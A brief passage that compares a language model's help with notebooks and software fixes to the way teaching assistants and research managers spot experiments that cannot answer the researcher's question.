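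A language model can already explain most of what is in a notebook and can often fix the software problem. It may not catch that someone is spending two days on an experiment that could not answer their question. A teaching assistant who walks round the room and asks people what they are trying to find out is more likely to catch this, and a research manager does much the same in weekly meetings.
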